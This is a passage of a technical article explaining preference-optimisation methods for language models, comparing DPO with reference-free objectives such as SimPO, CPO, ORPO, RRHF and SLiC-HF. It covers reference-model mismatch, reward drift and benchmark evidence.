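# Preference optimisation without a reference model, and the risk of unbounded reward drift

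## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and the reference model

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers collect prompts, obtain two answers to each, record which one a person or another model prefers, and adjust the language model to favour answers like the preferred ones. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The standard method for a fixed set of comparisons is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

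DPO trains one copy of the model, the policy π, and keeps a second copy, the reference model π_ref, frozen, usually at the policy's starting point. It scores an answer by how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Several later methods, including SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), drop the reference model and score answers by the policy's probabilities alone. This saves memory and brings training closer to the way a model generates text, but the objective no longer refers to the starting point. Researchers disagree about whether the gap between the scores of preferred and dispreferred answers can then grow without limit, and whether such growth harms the model.

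### The log-probability of an answer

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities, a factorisation from which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, begin their account of the field. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens,

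log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

No term in this sum of log-probabilities is positive, because no probability exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise the total. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each give −6.9 in natural logarithms, and twenty give −13.9. Comparing the raw sums of a long and a short answer therefore partly compares their lengths. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, call this length bias. Length normalisation divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives −0.69 in both cases.

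### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l. One dataset in the DPO experiments holds 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two answers and a label showing which one a person preferred. In some of their runs, Meng and colleagues instead sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, and used a separate ranking model to pick the best and the worst.

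A label gives an order but no size. To get from orders to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring w to l is

p(w preferred to l) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 2 gives 88%, and an advantage of 4 gives 98%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The model is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it implies preferences are transitive, whereas people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because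 different qualities decide different comparisons.

### The objective of RLHF and its solution

DPO descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that outputs r(x, y), by choosing the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable under Bradley-Terry. They then train the policy to write answers with high reward, subject to a penalty for leaving the reference model:

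maximise the average of r(x, y) over answers y written by the policy, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

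Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, so a policy that produces other kinds of answers can get high rewards for bad ones. Second, the penalty keeps the policy's answers varied. Without it, the best policy under this objective puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward.

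The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities for a given prompt add up to 1. Substituting the definition of KL into the objective and collecting terms gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt, so the formula gives the policy that maximises the objective.

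In this solution, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

Reaching the solution by reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that the usual pipeline holds in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. The policy must also write new answers at every step. Developers cannot apply the formula for π_opt directly instead, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer.

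### From RLHF to DPO in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues got round the partition function by running the formula backwards.

1. Solve for the reward. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Substitute this expression for both rewards in the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Cancel the partition function. The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for w and l and drops out of the difference.
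4. Put the trainable policy π in place of π_opt and take the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

The loss for one pair is then

−log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)) )

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The quantity β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is DPO's implicit reward: a score computed from the two language models, with no separate reward model. The difference between the implicit rewards of w and l is the reward margin. Policy and reference model normally start out identical, so every implicit reward begins at zero and every pair begins with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Long answers therefore start with no handicap, because DPO subtracts the reference model's equally low sum.

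DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of forum posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for summaries from PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a smaller task, writing film reviews with positive sentiment, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every measured level of KL divergence.

However, DPO does less than RLHF to keep the policy close to the reference model, because its loss doesn't compute a KL divergence. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during optimisation. A later section covers whether DPO itself limits the reward margin.

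### Three margins

DPO's loss depends only on differences between log-probabilities, so it is easier to follow in terms of margins. The absolute margin is the policy's log-probability of the chosen answer minus its log-probability of the rejected one. The reference margin is the same difference under the reference model, and the relative margin is the absolute margin minus the reference margin. DPO's loss for a pair is −log σ(β · relative margin), so its reward margin is β times the relative margin.

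*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair with an absolute margin of −1 and a reference margin of −3. The log-probabilities below are illustrative values that produce those margins.

| | Chosen answer w | Rejected answer l | Margin (w minus l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −14 | −13 | −1 (absolute) |
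| Log-probability under the reference model | −15 | −12 | −3 (reference) |
| Policy minus reference model | +1 | −1 | +2 (relative) |

With β at 1, the reward margin is 2. Under Bradley-Terry this corresponds to an 88% probability of the correct label, and the loss is 0.13. Yet the policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one, down from about 20 times under the reference model. A loss that used the absolute margin instead would be 1.31 for the same pair, and its gradient, which sets the size of the next training step, would be about six times as strong.

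A policy can satisfy the KL-regularised objective perfectly and still rank a pair the wrong way round if the reference model was wrong by enough and β is high enough. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrite the solution of the RLHF objective in terms of margins. The optimal policy's absolute margin equals the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by β. If the true reward difference in the example is 2, the optimal margin is −3 + 2 = −1, which matches the policy in the table, so DPO has not miscalculated. Halving β to 0.5 moves the optimum to +1 and puts the chosen answer ahead.

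### Reward drift and policy drift

"Drift" has two meanings in this field. Reward drift is the continued growth during training of the reward margin between two particular answers to a prompt, with no term that pulls the margin back. Policy drift is the policy's distance from its starting model across everything it might write, which researchers usually measure by KL divergence.

Suppose the log-probability of a rejected answer falls from −100 to −200 and almost nothing else changes. The absolute margin rises by 100, but the KL divergence hardly changes because the policy almost never produced that answer. Now suppose probability moves to answers outside the pair, and the chosen and rejected answers lose the same proportion of their probability. The margin stays the same, but the KL divergence grows because the policy now produces different text.

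In a real network, the reward margin and the model's distance from its starting point are not independent, because changing one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of other answers that share its words and patterns. Experiments are needed to determine how strongly they are linked. Meng and colleagues measured a low KL divergence from the starting model after training with SimPO, which has no KL term. They attributed this to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of pretrained models. A large reward margin therefore does not by itself show that a model has moved far from its starting point.

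### Offline and online training

In offline training, the preference pairs are fixed before training begins. In online training, the policy writes new answers as it changes, and a person or a reward model judges them. DPO in its original form is offline. Meng and colleagues used an intermediate arrangement in which the starting model wrote the answers, so the pairs resembled the policy's own output at first but did not change as the policy did.

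RLHF computes its KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy drifts towards answers that are unlikely under the reference model. An offline preference loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. If the policy starts to favour an answer that appears in no pair, the loss changes only if the probabilities of the paired answers also change. This is true of DPO as well as reference-free objectives.

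### How researchers measure the result

AlpacaEval 2, one of three benchmarks that recur in the experiments, has 805 instructions. A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the raw win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. This rate strongly favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), one model scored 22.9% when asked for brevity and 64.3% when asked for detail. The paper's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the score would be if both models' answers were equally long. With this correction, the same model scored 41.9% and 51.6%. Length-controlled scores still vary somewhat with the requested length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing that length shifted another model's score between 23% and 29%, a range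 wide enough to cover many of the differences between training methods.

Arena-Hard works in a similar way with 500 harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from questions users had asked chatbots on a public comparison site. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with known answers, so its score is accuracy and doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

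### The question

Deleting π_ref from the DPO loss leaves, in the simplest case, −log σ(β · absolute margin); SimPO adds length normalisation and a further constant. Yuan and colleagues see a trade-off in this step, because the training signal now agrees with the probabilities the model uses to generate text, but the loss no longer favours staying near the reference model. They do not establish how large either effect is.

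## How a reference model can misdirect training

DPO rewards the policy for improving on the reference model, but the finished policy generates answers using only its own probabilities. The implicit reward can therefore rank a pair correctly while the policy still assigns a higher probability to the worse answer, as in the previous section's example. The term "anchor mismatch" refers both to this conflict and to its usual source, a reference model that ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label.

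### When the reward and the probabilities disagree

Meng and colleagues looked for the conflict in UltraFeedback, a dataset of roughly 60,000 prompts with answers from several language models and scores from GPT-4. After DPO training, in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability per token. The policy had trained on these pairs, so poor generalisation can't explain the result.

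Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found the same thing in models released by other groups. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the models, including ones tuned with RLHF and ones tuned with DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, where guessing would give 50%, the DPO model Zephyr-7B ranked 42% of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token.

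To find out how much of this the objective itself explains, Chen and colleagues calculated the ranking accuracy of a policy that had reached the exact optimum. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the optimal policy satisfies

π_opt(w|x)/π_opt(l|x) = π_ref(w|x)/π_ref(l|x) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 to 1 and 80% of raters prefer the chosen one. With β at 1, the raters' odds of 4 to 1 only reduce the error to 5 to 1, so the optimal policy still ranks the pair wrongly. With β at 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power, a factor of about a million, and the optimal policy strongly favours the chosen answer. At the settings developers use, the objective should therefore correct most of the reference model's mistakes. For Zephyr, the median ideal accuracy over a range of β, meaning the share of pairs the optimal policy would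 rank correctly, was 99% by total log-probability and 98% by average log-probability. Across four models, actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal, so most of the failure occurs because training ends far from the optimum.

Answer length accounts for part of the low scores. Chosen answers are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probabilities and helps explain how a trained model can do worse than guessing. Averaging per token removes most of this effect. But Chen and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the average is only an approximate guide to what a model will write. The size of the mismatch depends on the measure, but Zephyr does little better than guessing on either.

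### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues then trained three models of their own, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on a dataset of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They tracked 1,000 training pairs over five passes through the data. The loss kept falling and the reward margins kept growing. Yet when the held-out loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs already in the right order.

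A short calculation explains this. The policy ranks a pair correctly once its absolute margin reaches zero. If the reference margin is −c, the relative margin at that moment is c, so the loss for the pair has to fall to

−log σ(βc)

before the ranking changes. Every pair starts at a loss of 0.69. With β at 1 and a reference margin of −3, the threshold is 0.049. The example pair in the previous section had a loss of 0.13, which looks like success if one sees only the loss, and its ranking was still wrong. With β at 0.1 the same reference margin gives an easy threshold of 0.55, but a reference margin of −50 gives 0.007. Margins of that size are possible because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens. The hard pairs in the experiment were indeed much longer than the easy ones. The easy pairs also tended to have less ambiguous labels, a detail that matters later for the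 question of which side is wrong when a label and a reference model disagree.

A model that ranks other people's answers more accurately may still write bad ones, and Chen and colleagues do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared ranking accuracy with win rate during DPO training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using 500 answers judged by GPT-4. Both measures rose early in training. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. In a second experiment, they multiplied the reference term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, and the two measures agreed better when the factor was larger. They speculate that pushing the reward margin too far damages writing abilities that the model acquired in pretraining.

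### Premature satisfaction

Yuan and colleagues trace the uncorrected rankings to the gradient of the DPO loss. For one pair, the gradient step raises the absolute margin with a strength of β times a weight:

weight = σ(−β · relative margin)

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks roughly exponentially once the relative margin is well above zero. A loss on the absolute margin has the same form, with the absolute margin in place of the relative one. The table shows the pair from the previous section, with β = 1 and a reference margin of −3, as training raises the policy's absolute margin.

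| Absolute margin | Weight under DPO | Weight without a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 (ranking about to change) | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |

At an absolute margin of −1, the policy still prefers the worse answer, but DPO's weight has dropped to 0.119, compared with 0.731 without the reference model. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. The training signal fades because the policy's margin is already higher than the reference model's, even though the policy doesn't yet rank the better answer first. The weight never reaches zero, so DPO keeps learning from such a pair, but more slowly.

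Whether the slowdown is a fault depends on how much we trust the reference model. If the true reward difference for this pair is 2, an absolute margin of −1 is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, as the previous section showed. The slowdown is a fault when the label is right and the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability only because it is a weak model.

The effect also depends on β, which the example sets much higher than most training runs do. At β = 0.01, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1 would give nearly equal weights, 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 without the reference model. The weights in the table would appear only if both margins were a hundred times as large, at −300 and −100. Premature satisfaction therefore matters little unless the reference model favours the rejected response by a margin that is large relative to 1/β.

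Negative reference margins are common. Yuan and colleagues computed margins on the full UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, the model after SFT, and the model after both SFT and SimPO. The better-trained models had fewer negative margins, but even with the SimPO version as the reference model, about 45% of pairs had one. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that a better reference model alone can't solve the problem.

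That percentage probably reflects length as well as quality. Yuan and colleagues used total log-probabilities, whereas SimPO trains the average per token, so a SimPO model can rank a pair correctly by its own measure and still count as wrong here. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-DPO* that the shorter answer in a pair from this dataset, UltraFeedback, is on average 46.5% shorter than the longer one.

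### HyPO: ignoring the reference model where it is wrong

The repair that Yuan and colleagues propose is Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. It changes one term of the loss, replacing the reference margin with the larger of the reference margin and zero:

−log σ( β · (absolute margin − max(0, reference margin)) )

HyPO is identical to DPO when the reference model already ranks the pair correctly. When the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO treats the reference as neutral and trains on the absolute margin, so the example pair gets a weight of 0.731 instead of 0.119.

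For a given state of the policy, HyPO gives a pair at least as much weight as either DPO or a reference-free loss, so it is not a compromise between them. For a pair with a reference margin of +3 and an absolute margin of +1, again with β at 1, a reference-free loss gives a weight of 0.269, since the policy already ranks the two responses correctly. DPO and HyPO both give 0.881, because the policy's margin is smaller than the reference model's. Clipping therefore removes the reference model's effect where it would lower the weight and keeps it where it would raise the weight.

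In the cleanest test of the idea, Yuan and colleagues trained the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B with DPO and with plain HyPO, using the same data, learning rate, β of 0.01 and reference model. The share of held-out pairs with a positive absolute margin rose from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4% under HyPO, which still left about 40% in the wrong order. In direct comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts, the judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9% of the time. The gains were moderate, and training took about the same time (7.1 hours against 7.2).

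The paper's headline result is much larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across two model families and two benchmarks. That version of HyPO had the further advantage of a reference model already trained with SimPO. It also subtracted a constant of 10 from the margin in its loss, so the policy had to beat the clipped reference margin by more. The ablation on Llama-3-8B, scored on AlpacaEval 2, shows how much each part contributes.

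| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 34.7% | 33.6% |
| Without the extra margin | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| Without the better reference model | 29.3% | 27.1% |
| Clipping only | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| DPO | 24.3% | 21.9% |

Clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points by which full HyPO beats DPO on the length-controlled measure. SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 30.7% on this measure in the same setting, and clipping beat it only when combined with a better reference model. On the raw win rate, clipping alone beat SimPO, 28.5% to 26.2%. Yuan and colleagues also tried the simpler repair of adding an SFT term to DPO, which brought DPO's length-controlled score to only 26.1%.

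HyPO treats every negative reference margin as an error by the reference model, but sometimes the label is wrong instead. When a rater or a scoring model picked the worse answer and the reference model correctly ranks the other answer higher, DPO's fading weight limits the damage. HyPO removes that protection and, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, may amplify wrong labels.

### The case for a better reference model

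The evidence so far could suggest that developers should weaken the reference model's influence as much as possible. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this by lowering β step by step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral SFT model on UltraFeedback and measured the ranking accuracy of both the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities, as well as the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2.

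| β | Reward ranks correctly | Policy ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

Lowering β, which weakens the constraint from the reference model, steadily brought the policy's ranking closer to the labels. The benchmark score rose too, until β fell from 0.01 to 0.005. That step produced the largest gain in ranking accuracy but cut the score by almost four points. A second model, Tulu-2-7B, was more fragile. Its score peaked at a β of 0.02 and fell below its starting level at 0.01, and at 0.005 the model produced degenerate text. In the Mistral runs, a weak constraint let the probabilities of a few tokens change drastically, especially that of the token that ends an answer. That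 token became less likely, and answers generally grew longer.

Liu and colleagues also removed the reference model and trained Mistral on the absolute margin alone, a loss equivalent to a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With the best β for each method, the reference-free model ranked 69.7% of pairs correctly, against 60.5% for DPO, but it scored 12.84 against DPO's 16.25 and its answers were about twice as long. This is good evidence that deleting the reference term and changing nothing else makes the objective worse. It is weaker evidence about SimPO and ORPO, which add other constraints when they remove the reference model and which Liu and colleagues did not train. They note that a published ORPO model scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. That is higher than the 13.42 of the public DPO model trained with β at 0.1 but lower than their own DPO run at 0.01, so a badly chosen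 β can make DPO look inferior.

How tightly the reference model should constrain the policy seems to depend on how good that model is. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β improved results for a Mistral model after basic SFT, despite a higher KL divergence, and suggested that a weak reference model should not constrain the policy tightly. In some settings with a stronger starting model, a large β worked better. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the SFT copy with a more capable reference model and retrained the same policies.

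| Model in training | Before DPO | Own SFT copy as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped each policy when it came from a related family. Mistral-7B gained four points from its instruction-tuned relative, and Tulu-2, which descends from Llama 2, gained a little from Llama 3. In both cases, the unrelated reference model did worse than a copy of the policy, and Tulu-2 ended up below its starting score. With a suitable strong reference model, the best β rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1. Two policies and two outside models are too few to establish what makes a reference model compatible, and Liu and colleagues leave that question open.

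Pan and colleagues avoid the compatibility problem by making the better reference model from the policy itself. In their method, Pre-DPO, a developer first trains the SFT model on the preference data with DPO or SimPO and freezes the result as a "guiding" reference model. The developer then trains the original SFT model on the same data with DPO, using the guiding model as the reference.

The argument for using a guide as the reference model relies on the same gradient weight as the argument about premature satisfaction. In ordinary DPO, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, whether or not it is useful. A guide that has already trained on the pairs gives them different weights from the start. Suppose β is 0.1 and the untrained policy has an absolute margin of −10 on two pairs. If the guide's margins are +10 on the first pair and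 −20 on the second, their weights are 0.88 and 0.27. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the guide was able to learn.

HyPO would instead raise the second pair's weight to 0.73, because it would clip the pair's negative reference margin to zero. Pan and colleagues regard such a pair as too hard or in conflict with the rest of the data, while Yuan and colleagues regard it as an error that training should correct more strongly. Which treatment is better depends on why the reference model's ranking differs from the label. Lowering the weight is sensible if the main reason is bad labels, but it wastes data if the main reason is gaps in what the reference model has learned. Settling this would take a dataset whose wrong labels are known.

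Pan and colleagues tested Pre-DPO on two model families, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by an average of 2.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 2.6. The largest AlpacaEval 2 gain, from 13.1% to 18.1%, came from using a SimPO guide for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The Arena-Hard score fell slightly in one of eight comparisons. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate can be as high as 1.8 points, so individual differences need some caution, but the direction was consistent.

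Because Pre-DPO trains the model twice, Pan and colleagues compared it with two passes of ordinary DPO on the 3-billion-parameter models. The second pass of DPO helped little, and the resulting models scored below those trained with Pre-DPO, at 11.0% against 12.5% when starting from the base model and 35.2% against 39.3% when starting from the instruction-tuned one. Extra training time therefore doesn't explain Pre-DPO's gain. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the better reference model worked best with a larger β, mostly between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas ordinary DPO had done best between 0.005 and 0.05.

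HyPO's ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing the better reference model from full HyPO lowered its score by 5.4 points, more than the 4.5 points that clipping alone added to DPO. The main problem with the usual reference model is therefore that it is weak. Using a guide instead also changes the reference model's purpose. In Pre-DPO, the frozen copy is no longer the policy's starting point, so DPO no longer measures how far the policy has moved from where it began. The reference model determines which pairs training emphasises, and it largely stops anchoring the policy to the original model.

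### The computing cost of a reference model

Removing the reference model also saves computation. At every training step, standard DPO runs both answers through the policy and the reference model, which has to stay in memory. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight H100 graphics processors, SimPO took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less peak memory per processor. Dropping one of the two models saves much less than half because the reference model is never updated, so it needs no gradients or optimiser state, which take up much of the memory in training.

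Even the memory saving is possible with a reference model if training is offline. The answers and the reference model stay fixed, so a developer can compute the two reference log-probabilities for each pair before training, store them and unload the reference model. Meng and colleagues note that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the implementation separates the reference passes from the optimisation in this way, although that was not standard practice when they wrote. The reference model still has to process every pair once, so some of the extra run time remains, but its share shrinks if training makes several passes over the data. This method doesn't work when the policy keeps writing new answers, because each one needs a new reference score.

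## How the reference-free objectives work

The first preference losses without a reference model were RRHF, which appeared in April 2023, about a month before DPO, and SLiC-HF, which appeared in May 2023. Both were meant as simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning, and neither came from DPO. CPO, ORPO and SimPO followed in the first half of 2024, along with MaPO, a method for image generators. All six compute the scores of the chosen and rejected answers from the policy alone. They differ in how they score an answer, how long they keep pushing the two scores apart, and whether they add an SFT term, which rewards a high probability of the chosen answer.

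In the formulas, S(y) is the summed log-probability log π(y|x), so S(w) − S(l) is the absolute margin. A(y) is the average log-probability per token, which is S(y) divided by the number of tokens in y.

### RRHF and SLiC-HF

RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) trains on a ranked list of answers to each prompt. The answers can come from the starting model, from other language models or from people, and a reward model or human raters supply the ranking. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each answer by A(y) and apply a ranking loss to every pair in the list. For a list of two answers, the full loss is

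max(0, A(l) − A(w)) − S(w)

While the rejected answer has the higher average, the first term raises A(w) and lowers A(l) with a constant weight of 1. Once the chosen answer is even slightly ahead, this term and its gradient are zero. The second term, an SFT term on the best answer in the list, keeps raising that answer's probability after the ranking is correct. Earlier ranking losses required a minimum gap between the scores. Yuan and colleagues dropped the requirement because results were good without it and tuning the gap took time.

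The RRHF paper omits the KL penalty because RRHF samples its answers before training, whereas PPO samples from a policy that keeps changing. Sampling beforehand prevents the policy from searching for new answers that the reward model overrates, which is one danger the penalty guards against, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves.

In tests with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, RRHF matched PPO. Both reached an average reward of −1.03, and human raters preferred RRHF's answers 27% of the time and PPO's 25%, and rated the rest as ties. With LLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, RRHF raised the reward from −1.89 to −1.34, but it also raised the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how improbable they are under a separate language model, from 21 to 67. PPO raised perplexity to 43.

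SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) uses the summed score and asks for a gap. The loss that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, propose is

max(0, δ − (S(w) − S(l))) − λ · S(t)

where t is a target answer, either a human-written one from the SFT data or the best of several samples from the model. The first part is a hinge loss. It raises S(w) and lowers S(l) with a weight of 1 until the absolute margin reaches δ, and then its gradient is zero. In the experiments δ was 1, so the push stopped once the chosen answer was e, or 2.7, times as probable as the rejected one.

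The SFT term replaces the KL penalty and needs no frozen copy of the model. An earlier study of the same loss tried both terms, and they performed about equally.

Zhao and colleagues tested SLiC-HF on summarising forum posts. A ranking model preferred summaries from their 770-million-parameter SFT model to human-written ones 45% of the time, and training it with SLiC-HF raised this to 86%. Human raters preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons, although the two did about equally well when their summaries were the same length.

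Training stabilised when the pairs came from the model's own samples. When they came directly from the human feedback data, whose summaries other models had written, the loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. The hinge was the same in both cases, so limiting how far training separates the two summaries in a pair did not by itself control what the model wrote.

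### CPO

Contrastive Preference Optimization (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these methods to start from DPO's formula. To avoid the memory and time that a second model requires, it replaces the reference model with a uniform distribution U, which gives every answer the same probability. The terms log U(w|x) and log U(l|x) are then equal and cancel, which leaves the absolute margin. U has to be uniform over whole answers, because a model that gave every token the same probability would make long answers less probable than short ones, and the two terms would cancel only for answers of equal length.

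Xu and colleagues justify the replacement with a theorem. If the reference model in DPO were an ideal policy whose answers followed the distribution of the preferred data exactly, the DPO loss could never exceed the loss with the uniform reference, up to a constant. Lowering the loss with the uniform reference would then lower an upper bound on the DPO loss, but would not necessarily minimise the DPO loss itself. The theorem also concerns an ideal reference that nobody has, while DPO normally uses the starting model. It therefore gives no assurance that the policy stays near its starting point.

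To keep the policy close to the preferred data, they add a constraint on the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the trained one. That divergence is the average of log π_ideal(w|x) − log π(w|x) over preferred answers. Only the second part depends on the policy, so the constraint reduces to an SFT term, and the full loss is

−log σ( β(S(w) − S(l)) ) − S(w)

Differentiating the CPO loss gives a weight of σ(−β · absolute margin), the same weight as in the "without a reference model" column of the previous section's table on premature satisfaction. A gradient step lowers S(l) with strength β · weight and raises S(w) with strength 1 + β · weight. With β at 0.1, the strength is at most 0.1 for the rejected answer and at least 1 for the chosen answer. CPO as written is therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty on the rejected answer.

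That balance suits machine translation, the task for which Xu and colleagues designed CPO, because even the rejected answer is usually good. For each source sentence, they had a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own 13-billion-parameter model. Two automatic quality estimators scored all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. One estimator rated the model's translations into English above the human ones 73% of the time, so imitating the human translations would have limited the model. After CPO on about 22,000 sentence pairs, the model matched or beat GPT-4 and the winners of translation competitions. However, two of the three estimators in the main comparison were also used to select the training pairs, so this evidence is not fully independent of the training signal.

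### ORPO

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, first fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on chosen answers alone and found that the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers rose together. During SFT, the model learns the general form of a dialogue answer, which chosen and rejected answers share, and nothing in the loss penalises rejected answers. ORPO adds that penalty to the SFT loss.

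Its score starts from P(y) = exp(A(y)), the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and converts this into odds, P(y)/(1 − P(y)). The loss is

−A(w) − λ log σ( log(odds(w)/odds(l)) )

The preference term has a weight of 1/(1 + odds(w)/odds(l)), which approaches zero as the chosen answer's odds grow relative to the rejected answer's. A gradient step raises A(w) with strength λ · weight/(1 − P(w)) and lowers A(l) with strength λ · weight/(1 − P(l)). The SFT term adds 1 to the push on A(w). The factor 1/(1 − P) grows as P rises, so it amplifies the gradient more when an answer is probable, although Hong and colleagues describe it as amplifying the gradient when an answer is improbable.

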